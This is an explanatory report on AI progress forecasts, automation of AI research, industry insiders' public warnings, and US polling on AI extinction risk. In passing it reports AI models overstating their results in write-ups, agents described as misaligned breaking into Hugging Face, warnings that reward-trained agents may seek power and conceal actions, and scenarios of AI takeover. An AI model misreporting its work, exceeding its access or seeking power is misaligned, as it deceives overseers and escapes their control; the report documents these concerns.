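METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

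These failures could mean that AI's judgement is improving just as fast but started further behind. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, with horizons of very different lengths. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how AI performs inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in its own work.

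A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If messy work improved as fast as tidy work, doubling every 3.6 months, it would be only about a year and a half behind. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period to judge by, but if the gap keeps widening for another year, the forecasts of human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 will probably be wrong.

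### Is AI automating AI research?

AI that is bad at running an office could still speed up the arrival of human-level AI if it is good at AI research. The most worrying evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward to 2027. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

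AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower, covering only the models' abilities on well-specified tasks, and relied partly on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less specialised for tests than other companies' models.

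Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a public report in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one indicator in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97.

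METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck ahead and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

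Epoch AI tested AI's research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so it is unclear whether they could have invented it.

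This is only one research problem, but it suggests how METR's and Epoch's findings could both be right. AI could speed up research by saving researchers a great deal of time on programming and experiments, while people still supply most of the important ideas. In July, OpenAI also judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

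The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how far automation has gone. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining work becomes a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa has explained that if researchers spend half their time deciding what to try and interpreting the results, even instant, free code could only double the number of experiments.

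A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. Perhaps something changed in those weeks, or perhaps he was using the term loosely to mean any help that AI gives its developers. A steady trend in the company's own measurements is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it would be slow to show a change that had just begun.

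In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI took over AI research. They were asked whether a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

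When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5% and the superforecasters put it at 18%. Evidence of that ability would therefore settle most of their disagreement about speed, but little of their disagreement about the consequences. The experts gave a median of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. That gap did not close when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. With only eighteen participants, these figures are rough, but they suggest that someone can accept that AI will automate AI research and still expect the world to stay much as it is.

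### Have forecasters been too fast or too slow?

If enthusiasm for AI makes people overestimate it, the participants in AI Digest's 2025 survey should have forecast too much progress, since they expected human-level AI unusually soon. Epoch AI compared some of their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
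| Score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They underestimated AI's progress in hacking and greatly underestimated revenue, but overestimated public concern and AI's progress in fixing software. Revenue is especially interesting because it doesn't depend on a test. Sales nearly quintupled in a year, which suggests that AI was becoming more useful as well as better at tests, though some customers may have bought it because of hype.

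More aggressive forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In the summer of 2025, a commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year. According to Metavert, GPT-5.2 reached just over an hour in December, and Claude Mythos Preview reached only about three hours the following April.

Since then, forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. So far, METR's figure of about a working week falls between the two predictions, although METR had changed the tasks by the time it produced that figure.

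*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites another forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that by the end of the decade AI models would be able to solve problems that take a person half an hour, without writing out their reasoning. In September, Astra could probably do this for problems that take a person between 15 and 40 minutes. This ability is also bad for safety, because people can't inspect reasoning that a model never writes down.

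Forecasters' recent errors are a reason to expect AI to pass the next tests sooner than they predict. But most of those errors were about tests, so they are a weaker reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

### Would superintelligence follow soon after?

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation of people, which is a higher bar than outperforming the best individuals. They describe four ways that human-level AI could lead to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI systems working together, and recursive self-improvement. More than one could happen at once.

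Genewein and colleagues begin their case for rapid progress with effective compute. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase every year. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

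Companies may not be able to keep raising their spending that quickly. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that could afford to run a thousand copies of the first human-level AI could run about a million five years later for the same money (4⁵ = 1,024).

A million such copies may not amount to superintelligence. A million average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster, but a large research organisation can do things that none of its members could do alone. Much also depends on how much ability the extra computing power adds. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI will improve by one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow tenfold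 every year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between.

They therefore think nobody can rule out superintelligence following quickly, but they don't predict that it will. They also expect shortages and other obstacles to slow any explosive growth eventually, though they don't know when. Even a superintelligence might be unable to cure ageing or build whatever it liked from individual atoms. Most AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected a slower transition.

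AI's uneven abilities could make the transition shorter than those researchers expected. AI can already prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it has trouble designing a useful test. It will reach human level only when its weakest important skills catch up, and by then its strongest may be far beyond anyone's. The first human-level AI might be as good as an ordinary manager at running a team and also be the best mathematician and hacker in the world. AI could also become dangerous before it reaches human level, since a system that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion could do enormous harm without being a good manager.

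## What have people inside the AI industry said in public?

Employees of AI companies often use new models months before outsiders can, so they see early how fast AI is improving. Since 2023 many of them have signed public statements about the danger. These statements differ considerably in content, though news reports tend to treat them as one repeated warning.

### What did the signers ask for?

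In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

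Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most-cited living AI scientists. Someone who put the risk at only 1% could honestly sign the statement. It also didn't commit signers to any specific action, so executives could sign it and continue building AI.

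In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The other signatories included people who agree on little else, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

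*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Its signers all work at AI companies and include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

| Statement | What signers asked for | Immediate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Yes |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No |
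| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Yes, for superintelligence |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research | No |

The July signers wanted the world to be able to slow or stop AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

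People who signed the same statement had different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology, could agree with her on that.

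### A resignation and its aftermath

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning on 6 September 2026, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later and left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He thought researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected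 a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

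Paul Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. The six months after that, he wrote, could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also warned that companies train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

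Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave an estimate that he called "ridiculously high" in a video released at the end of the month. The video was one of several that the non-profit Palisade Research collected from current and former AI lab staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

The estimates sound alike but describe different events and periods:

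| Who | What would happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | The same | Within three years | 15% |
| Nanda, September | AI leads to human extinction | No deadline reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |

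Christiano's September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. He put the chance of losing control at 4% in the first year and 15% over three years. If people still have control after the first year, that means about an 11.5% chance of losing it over the next two, or roughly 6% a year.

The November figure comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in an interview published the day before, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If both numbers rest on the same assumptions, and any takeover would need such a system, his estimates imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if the system exists.

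Christiano's later figure for the coming year was more than double the one he gave ten weeks earlier, but the two may not measure the same risk. In September he gave an "all-things-considered" risk, which allows for the possibility that people respond to the danger, and the later figure may not. He had also warned that his numbers did not come from a model capable of precise or stable estimates. Hinton's estimates have also varied. He has suggested telling governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, but in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%.

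### What do the chief executives want?

In January, Amodei had already criticised "doomerism" for its exaggerated language, but he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The weekend after Coxon resigned, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went further and argued that companies must slow down.

He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought agents as misaligned as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

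Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees so they could check what the companies were doing. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

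Huamani (2026) collected the replies in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, though still rapid. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

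Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws".

Geoffrey Irving thought even the supporters were asking for too little. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot'," he told Reuters, in the report The Jerusalem Post carried. He accused the companies of exaggerating how much they depend on one another to slow down. Christiano's statement partly supports him because it lists slowing development among the things a company can do alone.

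### November

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, more critics spoke out against the company. The Center for AI Safety had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out much of the case against it. Anthropic had warned for years about AI that builds AI, but it disclosed in its filing for investors that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. The company had also abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development earlier in the year. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces", one for the public and one for investors.

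Not all the signers shared Tegmark's fears. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over, and other signers want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some also had commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. A person could sign because they believed that Anthropic was endangering humanity, or that its talk of danger was giving it too much political influence.

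Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. In it, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

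The delay is more informative than another signature because Anthropic gives something up by delaying, but the delay is small. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay.

Amodei also objects to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that the risk depends on their choices, but a forecaster can include those choices in an estimate, as Christiano did in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. That omission matters because Hubinger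 has admitted that there is no plan for superintelligence.

### How did Washington respond?

The Trump administration at first rejected a slowdown. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The Associated Press reported that on 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed Trump's opposition, competition and the pursuit of profit among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

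Trump's tone then softened, more than his position on binding rules did. In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

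Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Congress has not passed it.

### What do researchers say anonymously?

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They didn't name the researchers in the results, and people may speak differently when their employers, investors and colleagues can't identify them. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits.

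Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, for reasons such as a shortage of computing power.

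The biggest disagreement was between company researchers and academics. Company researchers tended to see a fairly clear path to automated research, and said they regularly discussed its consequences at work, with encouragement from their leaders. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student said anyone who brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

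Company researchers may be better informed, since they have seen sceptical predictions fail first-hand. But some participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors what their technology can do. Academics also have an incentive to be critical, because reviewers reward it.

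The 20 out of 25 isn't an estimate of what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through personal contacts. They also report one finding inconsistently. In their summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use, but in the detailed results, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to do so.

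### Are the warnings marketing?

A warning that a product could kill everyone is also a boast about its power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf's main objection is his doubt that the industry should regulate itself, which would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere.

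Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support, since he writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether it would protect the leaders depends on the rules: companies would stay in roughly their current order if they all had to improve at the same limited rate, but those behind could catch up if they all had to stop at the same level. Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that were behind Anthropic, yet they took opposite sides, so simple self-interest doesn't seem to explain the executives' replies either.

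The evidence suggests that insiders believe their own warnings. Coxon gave up his career in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be poor advertising for a company that markets itself on safety. In 2025, researchers described the same fears in interviews that could not improve their reputations.

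Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence, because American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and their lawyers would rather list too many than too few.

Employees can be sincere about the danger while their employers act as if it were small. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. But OpenAI said in September that it would put off selling shares this year while it continued its safety work.

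### Why can't signatures show how common a view is?

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees. A hundred of them think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the other 900 think the chance is below 1%. Ten of the worried employees say so in public. Nobody posts "I think we'll probably be fine", because it isn't news and might sound complacent. The public then sees only estimates of 10% or more, even though nine in ten employees think the chance is below 1%.

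A worried employee might also stay silent to protect a job, or refuse to sign a statement because its demands are too weak. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatures, so at least that many employees support its request, but their share of the workforce depends on how many people could have signed. It would be about 14% if 10,000 could have, and about 1.4% if 100,000 could have. We also don't know how many of the rest disagree, since nobody asked them.

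Signatures are better evidence that some experts hold a view than of how many do. When the chief scientist of OpenAI and the head of alignment science at Anthropic both say that nobody has solved alignment, it is not plausible that only outsiders worry about it. The 110 million views of Coxon's post are even weaker evidence of how many people agree with him, because they include readers who disagreed.

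## How has public opinion on the danger changed?

Opinion polls are a better guide than view counts because pollsters choose whom to ask. But polls can show that opinion has changed only if pollsters ask similar people the same question more than once. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that few surveys about AI do this.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest a trend that never happened. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults what effect high-level machine intelligence would have on humanity (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). About 12% said "extremely bad", a category that included possible human extinction, and another 22% said "on balance bad". Five years later, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*.

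The 12% from 2018 and the 61% from 2023 aren't directly comparable, because the first question was about what would happen and the second was about what could happen. An optimist who saw some chance of disaster would have been counted only in the 61%, so the difference doesn't show that fear rose fivefold.

In the 2018 survey, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier gave a 50% chance that machines would meet a stricter standard by 2061. The public was probably guessing, but its forecast seems more plausible now than it did then.

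### The same question, year after year

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the full series:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
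| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all the change came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. The latest figures come from a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026, before the September warnings.

People can tell Pew they are concerned about AI in daily life because of jobs or schools, without ever having thought about extinction. Pew's question also misses any increase in worry since 2023 among people who were already more concerned than excited that year.

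The polling company YouGov asks directly about extinction. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It has repeated the question several times, mostly with samples of between 1,100 and 2,000:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
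| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first poll came soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and YouGov worried that asking about the letter first had put the idea of AI ending humanity into people's heads. So YouGov ran another poll that month without the letter question, and added the option to answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% chose that answer, and 46% were again concerned.

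YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern that November, and by the end of 2024 concern had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reports. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) found that it then recovered. With samples of about 1,100, a difference between two polls is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about five points. The fall and the recovery were both larger than that, but the rise from 43% to 45% was not. In the spring of 2026, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier, though AI had improved enormously in that time.

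Americans' general view of AI did get worse, mostly in 2025. The share who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a telephone survey of 1,397 adults.

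Opinion then seems to have stopped worsening for a while. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the center could check whether individuals had changed their minds. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, which suggests the survey could detect a real change of opinion.

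### More likely than worrying

A YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, conducted for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, attracted more attention than any of the trends. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

These answers are hard to take at face value. Android Central reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have called both statements likely. Someone could believe both, since a fairly unintelligent machine in charge of missiles could be uncontrollable, but probably few people had that in mind. When YouGov asked a plainer question the following spring, 54% said that AI already was, or was likely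 to become, more intelligent than people.

More people also called the destruction of humanity likely in October than told YouGov they were concerned about it in June or the following April. Some of them may be resigned to it. A simpler explanation is that "somewhat likely" is an easy answer when a pollster suggests something alarming, so the 53% is not directly comparable with YouGov's own series.

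### The polls after the warnings

Several pollsters asked about the danger in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Public First began the first of these polls, for Politico, five days later, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed that week. Quinnipiac University Poll published a second release at the end of September, with the same title as its March release, and AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October.

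| Poll | When, and how many adults | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
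| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The Politico figures add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But that total includes people who called the risk "moderate", and only 37% thought it was significant or worse. The headline also refers to fear, whereas the poll asked how large the risk was, and people can recognise a risk without feeling much fear. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, goes well beyond the poll's findings, though he also reports that only 22% saw very little risk or none.

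Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who was at least somewhat concerned about a potential threat. When the pollster asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves, which is the danger the rival-species argument describes.

The polls show that most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but the results differ on how much. Politico found that 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose, while another 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*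 (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, and 14% did the reverse.

### Did September change anyone's mind?

None of these figures shows that the warnings changed opinion, because a large majority might have given the same answers in August. Pew's and Annenberg's latest surveys had both ended by then, so they can't show whether opinion changed either.

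Quinnipiac's polls provide the clearest comparison. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. The warnings and weeks of headlines about extinction made no visible difference to this answer. However, the question could have missed the change that the warnings were meant to cause, because someone newly afraid of superintelligence could still have thought that AI would be useful at work the next year.

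Concern about extinction itself appears to have risen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about it in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That spring, YouGov had found that 45% of all Americans were concerned, which is close to the conservative figure and far below the liberal one. Unless moderates had become less worried, the national figure must have gone up.

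That still doesn't show that the warnings were responsible. Liberals had more than three years to change their minds, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, points to a recent increase in concern. This is the best reason to think that what happened in September changed some minds, though Quinnipiac's flat result suggests that it didn't change very many.

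Attention to the danger is easier to judge. Quinnipiac's March release covered jobs, medical scans, political adverts and data centres, but not human survival. Its September release put survival in the headline and opened by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Some of the apparent surge in fear came from pollsters asking about it more often.

In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who talked about the end of humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. But worry about extinction fell by ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, when the pause letter was recent, and it could fall again once the news turns to other subjects.

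### A new gap between left and right

In 2023 fear of AI had no obvious political side. It has one now, although the size of the gap depends on the question:

| Poll | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023: concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov, early 2026: concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
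| Quinnipiac, March 2026: very concerned about AI | 49% of Democrats | 28% of Republicans |
| Politico, September 2026: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| YouGov, September 2026: concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| YouGov, September 2026: AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

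The YouGov poll in the second row asked about technology in general, not AI. That poll and Quinnipiac's from March show that the gap existed before September, so the warnings didn't create it, though they may have widened it. Pew's surveys also suggest that the change was gradual. Republicans were the more worried party from 2021, but by June 2025 the two parties were level at about 50%.

One possible explanation is that Americans take cues from politicians on their own side, such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, who disagree about the danger. The polls can't test this, and it does not explain why so many Republicans disagree with Trump.

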